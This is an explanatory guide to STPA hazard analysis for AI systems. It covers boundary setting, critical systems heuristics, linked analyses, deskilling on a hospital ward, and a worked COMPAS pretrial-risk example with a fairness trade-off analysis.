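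If the loss can still occur when the constraints are met, the analysts should find out why. They may have missed a hazard, in which case they should add it and leave the boundary unchanged. They may have relied on a false assumption about the environment, such as that test results arrive within hours. Or the loss may come from a state the system has to be in to do its job. STPA does not count such a state as a hazard, so no constraint forbids it. For example, a hospital buys a sepsis tool for its accurate warnings, but nurses may stop looking for sepsis themselves because the warnings are so good.

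Some constraints also depend on outsiders. In an example from the *STPA Handbook*, a chemical plant that releases toxic material must detect the release and take appropriate measures. If those measures include evacuating a town, the plant cannot satisfy the constraint alone.

Informing someone is different from influencing them. The developers of the sepsis tool can inform a hospital that they assumed fast test results. They have influence if they can refuse to install the tool where the laboratory is slow. A team that claims to have no influence should record whom it contacted and what replies it received, because the claim is convenient and easy to make.

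| Situation | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No stakeholder finds the loss unacceptable | Leave it off the list and record why | A rival loses sales to a better tool |
| Constraints inside the boundary prevent the loss | Keep the boundary | The trail app stops recommending paths through nesting sites |
| The loss survives, and the analysts' own organisation controls the missing factor | Move the boundary | A hospital adds its laboratory to its analysis of the sepsis tool |
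| The loss survives, and an independent party controls the factor and will cooperate | Run a second analysis at a higher level | A health service studies how nurses learn to recognise sepsis |
| The loss survives, and the party in control will not listen | Record the loss as unaddressed, or reconsider building the system | A police force refuses to discuss how it uses a crime prediction tool |
| The loss survives, and nobody controls the factor | Tighten the inside constraints, and if that makes the system useless, reconsider building it | A driverless truck cannot see people in fog, so it must stop whenever fog forms |

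When a team leaves a loss unaddressed, it should record who would suffer the loss, what the missing factor is, who controls that factor and whom the team has told. A record alone doesn't protect anyone, so it is a reasonable response only to mild or reversible losses. If the loss is a death or a wrongful arrest, the team should ask whether to build the system at all.

That question is hard to raise late in a project. Kroll and colleagues point out that permission to voice a concern does not prevent the outcome, which depends on whether the organisation agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. Before spending much money on a project, managers could therefore name the losses that would stop it if left unaddressed.

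### The case for looking further out

Looking beyond a predefined boundary can reveal more solutions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes a search for designs that would prevent each hazard, make it less likely, make it less likely to cause a loss, or make the loss less severe. With help from a language model, the search produced 10 to 15 possible designs per hazard. Changing what the trail app recommends would prevent the hazard to the dunes. A fence would make a bad recommendation less likely to cause a loss, and restoring damaged habitat would make the loss less severe, but the developers would need the park authority for both. They therefore have a reason to talk to the park authority even if they don't widen their boundary.

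Software that predicts where crime will happen gives a stronger reason to widen the analysis. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) considers a model whose developers have tested its output for bias. Police officers still use discretion, and if they already over-police certain neighbourhoods, they will make more arrests there. Developers may then retrain the model on those arrests.

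Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a month, but the police spend twice as many hours in the first and make 20 arrests there and 10 in the second. A model trained on arrests will rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. If the police then divide their hours according to the ratings, they will probably make 20 and 10 arrests again, and the predictions will look accurate. The arrest records would not show that both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime.

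Dobbe suggests that the designer include in the system both the setting the data comes from and the setting where people use the tool. This is hard to reconcile with the control criterion, which Dobbe also recommends, when a software supplier does the analysis, because the supplier has little control over patrols. The two are easier to reconcile if the police force does the analysis, because it controls both how officers collect the data and how they use the predictions. A supplier can still make a sale conditional on how the force will use the tool, or decide not to sell.

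Dobbe recommends also analysing the institutions around the system when there are conditions that developers don't control, so that someone is responsible for each hazard. Dobbe gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that the authorities had used a risk classification system. Dobbe argues that if the designers had considered what a wrong accusation would do to a family, they could have written constraints to prevent it, including a proper way to contest the decision. This is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight. Dobbe also describes the software as part of a wider policy that dehumanised the families, so a better analysis of the software might not have been enough.

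Kroll and colleagues treat the organisation that runs a system as one of the parts its safety depends on. For example, a company's bias test protects very few people if managers routinely release products that fail it. An analysis that covered the test but not the managers would leave out the most important decision, which is whether to release a product that fails.

In Kroll and colleagues' account of systems safety, analysts include only as much of a system's development, operation and management as they need to trace the paths to the losses they have defined. This rule excludes anything that has no bearing on a listed loss, but not causes that nobody on the project can change. A team that followed it alone could therefore spend months on findings it cannot use.

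There is also an argument from efficiency. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, separates three levels of cause:

- the events that lead directly to a loss, such as an explosion
- the conditions behind those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who missed a signal
- systemic factors, such as complacency, production pressure and poor feedback

The events in an accident are usually unique to it, but systemic factors contribute to many losses across an organisation or industry. If a hospital analysed 30 AI tools separately, each analysis might find that staff are too busy to report problems. A single analysis of the hospital's management could find the same problem, and the managers could act on it.

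### Every boundary is also a value judgement

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist, has argued since the 1980s that setting the boundary is a choice about whose interests count as well as a technical choice. He argues in *A Brief Introduction to CSH* that boundary judgements determine which observations and values people treat as relevant. For example, laboratory overtime is relevant to an analysis of the sepsis tool only if the analysts have decided that the laboratory matters.

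Ulrich's method, critical systems heuristics, consists of 12 questions. *Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) arranges them in four groups, which cover the system's motivation, who controls it, whose knowledge it relies on, and what makes it legitimate to the people it affects. Users of the method answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. The table applies four of the questions to the sepsis tool, with illustrative answers.

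| Question | How things are | How they ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Babies now on the ward | Babies born in later years as well |
| What do the developers control? | The warning threshold and the screen | Also the training that comes with the tool |
| What is outside their control? | Nursing schools and independent evaluators | Nursing schools and independent evaluators |
| Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | Nobody | A parents' association |

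The second row matters because developers can mistake their present contract for the limit of their control. They could negotiate a different one.

The third row has the same answer in both columns because more control is not always better. Ulrich and Reynolds argue that some factors, such as independent expertise, should stay outside the decision makers' control, since otherwise everyone depends on the people in charge and nobody can hold them to account. If the sepsis tool's developers directed the hospital's outside evaluators, they would control more of what leads to a loss, but the hospital would lose a check on the developers. Here, a second analysis with a different owner is better than moving the boundary.

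Ulrich wants analysts to be open about where they stopped widening the analysis and to let others challenge that choice. Every analysis leaves something out, and once people act on it, the omissions serve some of them better than others. Ulrich does not think the solution is to keep widening. The American systems theorist C. West Churchman wanted analysts to take in more and more of the world, which Ulrich calls "a heroic enterprise" that never ends. Ulrich (2022) adds in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* that no method can find the right boundary, and that choosing one is a matter of legitimacy to be settled through democratic decision-making.

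An engineer with a deadline may find this frustrating. One reader who had used the questions in a master's project told Ulrich that interviewees liked the idea but that the wording was hard to use. Ulrich replied that short versions are enough for most people. Ulrich and Reynolds's case studies concern natural resources in Botswana and Guyana, but Becker, in *Critical Systems Thinking and Design*, reports combining the method with a standard approach to writing software requirements. These examples suggest that people can use the questions in quite different fields, but they don't show that using them prevents losses.

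The questions are still useful for checking the answers to the four-question test. Someone other than the developers should review any claim that no stakeholder finds a loss unacceptable, or that the team has no influence over the people who could prevent it.

### The case for keeping the levels apart

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* argues against a wider analysis. It applies STPA to a generic frontier AI company, draws the boundary around the company, and defines losses from the company's point of view. The researchers acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, but they reply that society is a higher-level stakeholder that the company affects through what it produces. If someone steals the company's technology, the company loses intellectual property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of that technology. The researchers also assign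 loss of life and loss of human control over critical infrastructure to the higher level. They argue that mixing the levels would blur the boundary and make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements".

Keeping the analysis narrow makes sense for some requirements. A team inside a company cannot write useful requirements for how governments should respond after a dangerous model has spread, because the company does not control those governments. The trail app's 1,159 hazards also show how quickly an analysis can grow when a team tries to consider everyone.

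However, the argument assumes that the list of losses must match the system boundary, which STPA does not require. The analysts of a nuclear plant can list deaths in the city without analysing how the city works. An AI company could do the same. For example, one hazard might be that an outsider obtains a copy of its model, which could lead both to lost intellectual property and to attacks on the public. The constraint is the same for both losses, so the company can add the public's loss to the list without widening the boundary.

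Counting losses to society changes how much effort the company has to put into security. If it counts only its own intellectual property, it may reasonably stop paying for more security once the extra protection costs more than the property is worth. If people could die, stopping there may be much too early. The difference between levels is a good reason for the company not to analyse the whole of society, but it doesn't justify leaving society's losses off its list.

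### Two linked analyses, and who owns the higher one

A second analysis at a higher level can cover outside causes without making the first one unmanageable, provided that the two stay connected. They could work together like this:

1. The original team writes down the outside loss and the factor it cannot control.
2. The people doing the higher analysis check whether that factor is a hazard at their level, and derive a constraint from it.
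3. They give the constraint to a party that has the power to satisfy it.
4. They send the original team a requirement for any part that it can satisfy.
5. The original team reports evidence that would show whether the arrangement is failing.

Suppose the developers of the sepsis tool assume that test results arrive within six hours, but the hospital's laboratory often takes two days. The hospital's analysis would include the hazard that urgent results arrive too late to guide treatment. The hospital's managers could make the head of the laboratory responsible for returning results within six hours, and require the developers to limit warnings to the number the laboratory can handle. The developers would then report how many warnings the tool gives on each shift.

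PHASE links its boundaries in a similar way, but Rismani and colleagues did not focus them on governance inside or outside companies. They expect PHASE to work there because people in other fields have already used STPA to improve governance. Linked analyses therefore seem a sensible answer to both sides of the argument, but there is still little evidence that they work for AI systems.

The higher analysis also needs an owner who has authority over the missing factor, receives information from the original team, and does not depend on that team's approval. For the slow laboratory, this is the hospital's management, and for the dunes it is the park authority. For society's losses from frontier AI, it would probably have to be a regulator or another public body, which may know much less about the systems than the companies do. A developer can ask for the higher analysis and supply information,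 but will rarely have the authority to own it.

Kroll and colleagues discuss when a company can be trusted to bind itself. Many large technology companies set a limit in advance on how often a service may fail, and engineers can delay new features once the service exceeds it. Senior managers can often overrule the engineers, but the companies make this deliberately difficult and require a review afterwards. This works partly because outages cost the company money. Kroll and colleagues argue that where safety conflicts with a company's short-term and long-term interests, the obligation has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

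The original team should record the loss as unaddressed until a suitable owner has agreed to do the higher-level analysis. Claiming that such an analysis covers the loss would be misleading when nobody has started one.

### Losses that build up slowly

Some losses are harder to assign because no single system causes them. In the invented dunes example, the ecologists' limit of two failed nests a month allows one app to send up to 100 hikers past the nests. If five apps each send 60, every developer stays within the limit, but the 300 hikers together cause six nests to fail.

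STPA arguably covers this already, because the worst case for each app is that the others have used up the limit. Each app would then have to send no hikers. That matters little for one path through the dunes, but when a loss comes from a system's main purpose, the same reasoning would rule out the system altogether. A shared limit is often better, and someone who can see the total, such as the park authority, has to set it.

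*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* mentions deskilling, the gradual loss of skills that people no longer practise, as a harm that hazard analysis can anticipate. But deskilling is not one of the three hazards the paper examines in detail, so the paper doesn't show how an analyst would handle it.

A simple model shows why deskilling is easy to miss. Suppose a tenth of a ward's nurses leave each year and new nurses replace them. When the sepsis tool arrives, every nurse can recognise sepsis unaided, but only a quarter of the newcomers ever learn to. Let *f*(*t*) be the share of nurses who have the skill after *t* years. If the nurses who leave are typical of the ward, then:

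*f*(*t* + 1) = 0.9 × *f*(*t*) + 0.1 × 0.25

Starting from *f*(0) = 1, this gives *f*(*t*) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9^*t*.

| Years after the tool arrives | Nurses who can recognise sepsis unaided |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 34% |

The rates are invented, but the pattern would be similar for other plausible values. A review after one year would find almost nothing wrong. If the tool stopped working after ten years, about half the nurses could not take over.

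The four questions give a fairly clear answer for the tool's developers. Parents of future patients would find the loss unacceptable. The constraints inside the boundary would not prevent it, because accurate and timely warnings cause it. Hospitals and nursing schools control how nurses learn. The developers can tell them about the loss and may have some influence through the tool's design. For example, the tool could hide its warning until a nurse has recorded a judgement, although this would delay some warnings. The loss therefore calls for a second analysis, probably by the health service. A single hospital could do a lot by running regular drills, but it recruits nurses who trained elsewhere, and after 20 years it might have few people left who could teach the skill.

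If the developers keep the boundary and write a constraint that nurses must keep checking for themselves, the constraint may fail. Kroll and colleagues report that people are generally ineffective as backups for automation, because those who are not in active control become complacent and lose track of the situation. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. According to Dobbe, American accident investigators identified the driver's role as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. A constraint that relies on a person's attention therefore needs an organisation to keep checking that the person is paying attention.

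Analysts also need ways to study how a system's behaviour changes over time. Leveson (2003) combined STPA with system dynamics, which simulates such changes, to examine how organisational decisions affect risk. The ward model is a very small example of this approach. Dobbe, drawing on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, says that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when pressure to cut costs dominates, and that the drift is predictable enough to manage. If every ward counted the cases its staff suspect before the tool gives a warning, a health service could investigate when the national figure starts to fall.

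It is less clear who would start such an analysis. Each developer can truthfully say that its tool contributes little, and Rismani and colleagues warn that unsafe conditions can accumulate undetected between separate decision makers. The records of unaddressed losses could help. If 20 developers had each recorded deskilling, a regulator who read all the records would have good grounds for a higher-level analysis. But the regulator would probably have to demand them, because a developer gains little by volunteering that its product may leave nurses less skilled.

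## A worked example: a tool that scores defendants

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is American software that scores people from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Northpointe designed it for corrections departments, which run prisons and probation, and courts later started using it too. The PHASE guideline uses COMPAS as its running example, and the example shows how easily the first step of a safety analysis can go wrong.

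### The example in the PHASE guideline

Rismani and colleagues list four losses: Northpointe's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility, and privacy. They then draw three boundaries and name eight hazards.

| Boundary | Hazard | Losses it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A judge uses COMPAS in a criminal trial | The judge does not understand the prediction | Justice, judge's credibility |
| | The judge misuses the prediction | Justice, judge's credibility |
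| | The judge misuses the system | None given |
| Developers curate the data | The data is not properly anonymised | Reputation, privacy |
| | The data is of low quality | Reputation, justice |
| | The data does not cover specific racial groups | Justice, judge's credibility |
| Developers build the model | The model cannot predict reoffending accurately | Reputation, justice, judge's credibility |
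| | The developers do not understand how the model makes predictions | Reputation, justice |

The only stakeholders named in the losses are the vendor and the judge. The defendant's liberty is not listed. "Loss of justice" may be meant to include it, but it is unclear who loses what, so two analysts could disagree about whether that loss had occurred. Victims of later crimes are not covered. If a court releases someone with a low score who then attacks a neighbour, the neighbour's injury matches none of the four losses, even though PHASE tells analysts to check for death and injury first.

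Two of the hazards overlap, because a judge who misuses the prediction also misuses the system. "The judge misuses the system" leads to no listed loss, yet it is the hazard used in the guideline's later steps, where the judge enters incorrect data into COMPAS. Judges don't normally enter the data. In Wisconsin, the assessment uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview, according to the state Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they entered jail, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* by ProPublica, an American news organisation. A written description of the intended system would probably have prevented the mistake about who enters the data.

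The hazard "cannot predict reoffending accurately" is too vague to check. ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants by risk in the right order 63.6 percent of the time. Northpointe's own study reported 68 percent and cited a rule of thumb that 70 percent or more is satisfactory. By that rule the system is always in the hazardous state, so the hazard doesn't help the developers decide when to act.

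The privacy loss has only one hazard, which concerns the training data. But ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. An analyst who looked only at the training data would have missed this route. (The same openness allowed outsiders to study the tool's errors, so some stakeholders might not want the county to close it.)

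It would be unfair to expect a finished analysis from a short teaching example. Its boundaries cover data and development as well as the courtroom. But a team that copied it would protect the vendor before the defendant.

### Pretrial release, sentencing and supervision

Officials have used COMPAS for three decisions, which differ enough to need separate analyses. None of them is whether someone is guilty, which is what a trial decides, so "use in a criminal trial" is also the wrong description of the setting.

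| | Pretrial release | Sentencing | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Does the defendant wait for trial in jail or at home? | Does a convicted person go to prison, and for how long? | How closely do staff watch someone on probation or parole, and what treatment do they offer? |
| Who decides | A judge | A judge | Mostly corrections staff |
| What matters besides new crimes | Whether the defendant will return to court | Punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation | Which needs treatment could address |
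| What a wrongly high score can do | Keep an unconvicted person in jail | Send someone to prison who could have stayed in the community | Impose needless reporting, drug tests or treatment |

The time periods differ too. Northpointe's guide says the general score predicts a new offence within two years, but a judge deciding on pretrial release mainly needs to know about the months before the case ends.

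A high score can benefit the person who gets it, because some agencies use risk scores to direct help to people at high risk (Chouldechova, 2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*). However, the American Bar Association has warned that placing low-risk offenders among higher-risk ones may make them more likely to reoffend, so a wrongly high score could increase a defendant's risk of reoffending.

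American courts and corrections agencies still use risk assessment tools for bail, sentencing and parole. The company equivant now markets COMPAS as part of its Northpointe Suite. Practice varies from place to place, so a team analysing COMPAS today would have to find out which version its agency runs, for which decision, and with what cut-offs.

### The dispute over sentencing

Eric Loomis was charged in Wisconsin with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high for all three kinds of risk the tool measured. The report also contained a warning not to use the scores to decide how severe the punishment should be or whether to send Loomis to prison.

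The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors for the court to consider in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and gave the scores as one of several reasons for ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis appealed on three grounds: that the formula was secret, so nobody could check its accuracy; that the score described a group and not an individual; and that it took gender into account. Each is more specific than "loss of justice". If a team had asked defendants what they feared, it might have heard all three before any court used the tool.

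The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 but restricted how judges may use COMPAS.

| Judges may use the score to help decide | Judges may not use the score |
|---|---|
| Whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison | To determine whether someone goes to prison |
| Whether they can supervise someone safely in the community | As the deciding factor on whether supervision would be safe |
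| The conditions of probation and supervision | To determine how severe the sentence is |

The court also required written cautions with every score, including that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned its treatment of minority offenders.

These limits are hard to apply. A judge who decides that supervision in the community would be unsafe has usually decided on prison. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a difference that depends largely on the judge's private reasoning. Part of the evidence that the scores had not determined Loomis's sentence was the judge's own later statement that it would have been the same without them. That statement may well have been right, but people are not very good at knowing what influenced their decisions.

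The court requires judges to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. This is a better constraint because a reviewer can check the explanation against the record. It would be stronger if judges had to write down those factors before seeing the score.

Justice Abrahamson reported that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. The PHASE example lists developers not understanding the model as a hazard, but it doesn't list the possibility that nobody in the courtroom can explain it.

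Other parties described the ruling in ways that suited them. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* states in its headline that the court "Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", but later quotes the court's condition about limitations and cautions. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, the Wisconsin Department of Justice said in its *Brief in Opposition* (2017) that the judge had considered the score but had not based the sentence on it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

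### A corrected first step for pretrial release

Suppose a county and its court jointly analyse the use of COMPAS for pretrial release only. The system's purpose is to let as many people as possible wait for trial at home without endangering others or missing court. The system covers everything from the questionnaire at the jail to the judge's ruling, including the staff, the score cut-offs and the judge, as well as the decision to buy the tool. The vendor's formula is outside the system because the county can reject it but not change it. The entries below are illustrative, and a real team would need to check them with public defenders, people who have been in jail, and victims' organisations.

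| Stakeholder and value | Loss | Where it happens | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants: liberty | L-1: The court jails someone who would have returned for trial without reoffending | Inside | H-1: A defendant is in jail and the only recorded reason is a score | The court must record another sufficient reason before it jails anyone |
| Residents: safety | L-2: A released defendant kills, injures or robs someone | Outside | H-2: A defendant goes home before the judge has seen records of earlier violence or threats | The judge must see those records before releasing anyone |
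| Black and White defendants: equal protection from errors | L-3: Among people who would not have reoffended, one group goes to jail more often | Inside | H-3: Wrongly high scores are more common in one group, beyond an agreed limit | The difference must stay within the limit |
| Black and White defendants: equal standards of evidence | L-4: The court jails one group on weaker evidence of risk | Inside | H-4: The same score corresponds to different reoffending rates in the two groups, beyond an agreed limit | The difference must stay within the limit |
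| Defendants: a fair hearing | L-5: A defendant stays in jail without a chance to answer the evidence | Inside | H-5: The judge is using answers that the defendant has not been able to check | Defendants must be able to correct the answers before the judge sees the score |
| Defendants and families: privacy | L-6: Strangers learn private details about them | Outside | H-6: People with no role in the case can read the questionnaire | Only people with a role in the case may read it |

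Nobody can observe on the day of the hearing whether a defendant would reoffend, so H-1 and H-2 describe states that someone could find in the court's files. They won't cover every bad decision, and the later steps of STPA would probably suggest more hazards.

The list leaves out the vendor's reputation because a county has no duty to protect it, and the judge's credibility because it mostly depends on whether the other losses occur. A team that disagreed could keep either one at the lowest rank.

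H-4 also applies to other groups. In Broward County, 47.5 percent of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it. Adding a row for women would take the team very little work.

### How many people out of 1,000

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Their data covers people whom Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014, with criminal records up to April 2016, so it can't show how any current version of COMPAS performs. It is still useful for showing how to put a number on a loss.

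ProPublica counted errors among 7,214 people scored before trial. It treated medium and high scores (5 to 10) as predictions of reoffending, and counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested for a new offence within two years. 1,282 people had a medium or high score but did not reoffend, and 1,216 had a low score but did.

A later paper, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled the data. The mistake had raised the reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. Correcting it barely changes the error rates, but it does change the number of people affected by each kind of error. The last column below shows the recalculated numbers, assuming that the error rates stayed exactly the same.

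| Out of 1,000 people scored | ProPublica's data | With the corrected reoffending rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, did not reoffend | 372 | 432 |
| Medium or high score, did not reoffend | 178 | 206 |
| Low score, reoffended | 169 | 135 |
| Medium or high score, reoffended | 282 | 227 |

(The first column adds up to 1,001 because of rounding.)

The relevant figure for L-1 is the number of people whose scores were too high, which is 178, or about 206 after the correction. Their scores exposed them to a loss of liberty, but a judge still had to jail them. Not all of them were jailed, and these figures don't show how many were. If judges had jailed everyone with a medium or high score, about 206 of every 1,000 defendants would have gone to jail although they would not have reoffended. The correction also lowers the share of people with such scores who reoffended from 61 percent to about 52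 percent.

For L-2, the figure is 135 to 169, the number of people with low scores who reoffended. Some of them committed minor offences, so this is not a count of violent crimes.

If the county raised the cut-off, the tool would wrongly label fewer defendants high risk but miss more reoffenders. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high risk. A county that adopts any of these ratios has ranked the safety of residents above the liberty of defendants, and it should say so. Such a wide range suggests that choosing a ratio is mostly a matter of values.

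### The vendor's reply, and two losses that conflict

ProPublica's main finding was that the tool's errors differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of White defendants had a low score.

Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test and argued for predictive parity, which requires that people labelled high risk reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS did fairly well by that test, since 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of White defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. Other critics of ProPublica preferred calibration, a closely related test that requires each score to correspond to the same reoffending rate in every group. Chouldechova found that COMPAS approximately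 met that test too.

Both sides were right about the numbers, and the two tests conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend (its base rate), *PPV* the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, *FNR* the share of reoffenders the tool does not label high risk, and *FPR* the share of non-reoffenders it labels high risk.

1. In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels *Np*(1 − *FNR*) of them.
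2. For each person it labels correctly, it labels (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* people wrongly. This follows from the definition of *PPV*.
3. Dividing the wrongly labelled people by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who don't reoffend gives Chouldechova's equation:

*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

If two groups have the same *PPV* and *FNR* but different *p*, their *FPR* must also differ. In ProPublica's data, *p* was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants. The table shows the results of each rule if the tool missed 37 percent of reoffenders in both groups.

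| What the county keeps equal | What then differs | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 61 percent of people labelled high risk reoffend | Wrongly high scores: 42 percent of Black and 26 percent of White non-reoffenders | Black defendants who would not have reoffended (L-3) |
| 32 percent of non-reoffenders get a wrongly high score | Share of people labelled high risk who reoffend: 67 percent of Black and 56 percent of White defendants | White defendants, whom the court jails on weaker evidence (L-4) |

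Better engineering would not remove this conflict unless it made the predictions perfect. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Such scores can be calibrated and also have equal averages across the two groups, both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders, only if prediction is perfect or the groups' base rates are equal. Meeting these conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof also covers risk estimates made by human judges, so abandoning the software would not remove the conflict.

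The base rates are questionable because they count arrests, not crimes. As with crime prediction software, part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent may come from where the police patrol. The equation still holds for the measured rates, but a county that doubts the measurements should be more reluctant to accept L-3 in exchange for accuracy.

A county that cannot meet the constraints for both L-3 and L-4 has to choose limits for each and name the person who chose them. It can also make a wrongly high score less harmful. Chouldechova shows that if a high score always brings a harsher penalty, the average difference in penalty between two groups of non-reoffenders equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's gap of about 21 percentage points, if each high score added 30 days in jail, Black defendants who don't reoffend would spend an average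 of 6.4 more days there than white defendants who don't. If a high score led only to a hearing three days later, the difference would be 0.6 days. The county could make that change without altering the model, but it would have to check the effect on L-2.

### A job lost during detention

Now suppose that a defendant spends two weeks in jail before trial and is fired for missing work. The employer's decision is outside the boundary, so this is an outside loss. The four-question test gives these answers:

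1. **Is the loss unacceptable to a stakeholder?** Yes, to the defendant and probably to the family.
2. **Can the system still contribute when every constraint holds?** Yes. The court can have a good reason to detain someone, recorded in full, and the person can still lose a job. Even someone who is released at the first hearing may have missed several shifts by then.
3. **Does someone beyond the boundary control a missing factor?** Yes. The people who schedule hearings control how long defendants wait for one, the jail controls access to telephones, and employers control dismissals.
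4. **Can the analysts inform or influence them?** The county and its court can change the first two. They can only inform employers, for example with a letter confirming the date of release.

So the county should widen the boundary of its analysis to include hearing schedules and the jail's telephone rules. If the vendor were doing the analysis, it could only tell its customers about the problem, and they would need to run the wider analysis themselves.

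| Factor | Before the boundary moves | After it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first hearing | An assumption about the environment | A hazard: a defendant waits more than 24 hours for a judge |
| Telephone access in jail | Not considered | A hazard: a defendant cannot tell an employer about the absence |
| The employer's decision | Part of the environment | Still part of the environment |

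The 24-hour limit is only an example. The wider boundary would also help with other losses that grow with time in jail. The Intercept (2020) reports on a man who spent six months in jail after a risk assessment helped put him there. He had family obligations and didn't know how much longer he would wait, so he pleaded guilty and received five years of probation.

Losing a job because of detention may also raise a person's score if they are arrested again. In that case, the new score would be higher partly because of the county's earlier decision. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula includes whether a defendant has a job. Wisconsin's corrections department has said that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high violence score, even without any violent offence. The amount that unemployment alone adds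 to the score is not public. The staff who fill in the questionnaire could record why a person is out of work, so that the judge at least knows the reason.

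## Checking the first step, and how well it is done in practice

Most of the errors in the COMPAS example were visible in the documents from the first step, before anyone drew a control diagram. A reviewer can often find such errors by comparing these documents with one another. The reviewer should be someone other than the analysts, preferably working with a person from one of the affected groups.

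### A reviewer's checklist

| Product | What a good one looks like | How a failure shows later | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Includes the people the model scores, people who get extra work, and a named speaker for anyone absent | The control diagram has no place for an affected group | Trace the data and the output again, talk to the group or a proxy, and add its losses |
| Intended system | Someone could find out that any entry is wrong | Analysts disagree about whether a command is unsafe because they imagine different users | Name the users, places and conditions, and give each assumption a warning sign |
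| Losses | A short list in which each entry states who loses what | A loss has no hazard, or every hazard leads to every loss | Split vague entries and ask what state would lead to each one |
| System boundary | Includes what the designers and operators can change, with a reason for each exclusion | Loss scenarios keep ending at something "out of scope" | Find out who controls that cause, then move the boundary or inform them |
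| Hazards | Two people with the same records would agree on whether the state had occurred | Unsafe control actions repeat the hazard in other words | Describe the state without "unsafe", "misuse" or "poor" |
| Constraints | States a condition and leaves the design open | Engineers cannot write a test, or only one design would pass | Invert the hazard again |
| Exclusions and outside losses | Gives a reason, an owner and a review date | Someone complains about a harm the team once discussed and dropped | Reopen the entry with the person who complained |

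A quick way to check the losses and hazards together is to draw a grid, with losses across the top and hazards down the side, and mark which hazards lead to which losses. An empty column shows a loss that nobody is working to prevent, and an empty row shows a hazard with no stated reason to prevent it. If every cell is marked, the losses are probably too vague to tell the hazards apart.

Rismani and colleagues publish grids like this for their case studies. The grid for the insulin case has six hazards and four losses, and all 24 cells are marked. One of the losses is quality of life, which includes the patient's autonomy. But the only hazards for the device in use are that it gives too large or too small a dose. In the control diagram, the patient receives doses and has no direct way to send feedback to the pump or the algorithm. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions for this stage,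 none of them directly related to social or ethical risks, as one would expect when neither hazard concerns autonomy. A hazard such as "the patient cannot pause a dose" would have made them look for such actions.

In the sepsis grid for the ward, the patient privacy column is empty. The analysts may have decided that using the tool adds no risk to privacy, but they give no reason. The grid for preparing the data lists as a hazard that the training dataset "does" follow the privacy rules. The word "not" is missing, so the entry describes compliance instead of a hazard.

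The text-to-image case has a copying error. The stakeholder entry for the stage where a filmmaker uses the demo repeats the entry for data processing, which lists software engineers, responsible ML practitioners and lawyers. The introduction to the filmmaker's stage names the client, the filmmaker and the viewers. This is a slip in supplementary material, and a reader could find it in minutes without knowing any machine learning.

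### When to reopen the first step

PHASE advises analysts to update their work when the control structure changes. This is a good rule, but a team could retrain the sepsis model on data from another hospital without changing the control structure, so the rule would not call for an update.

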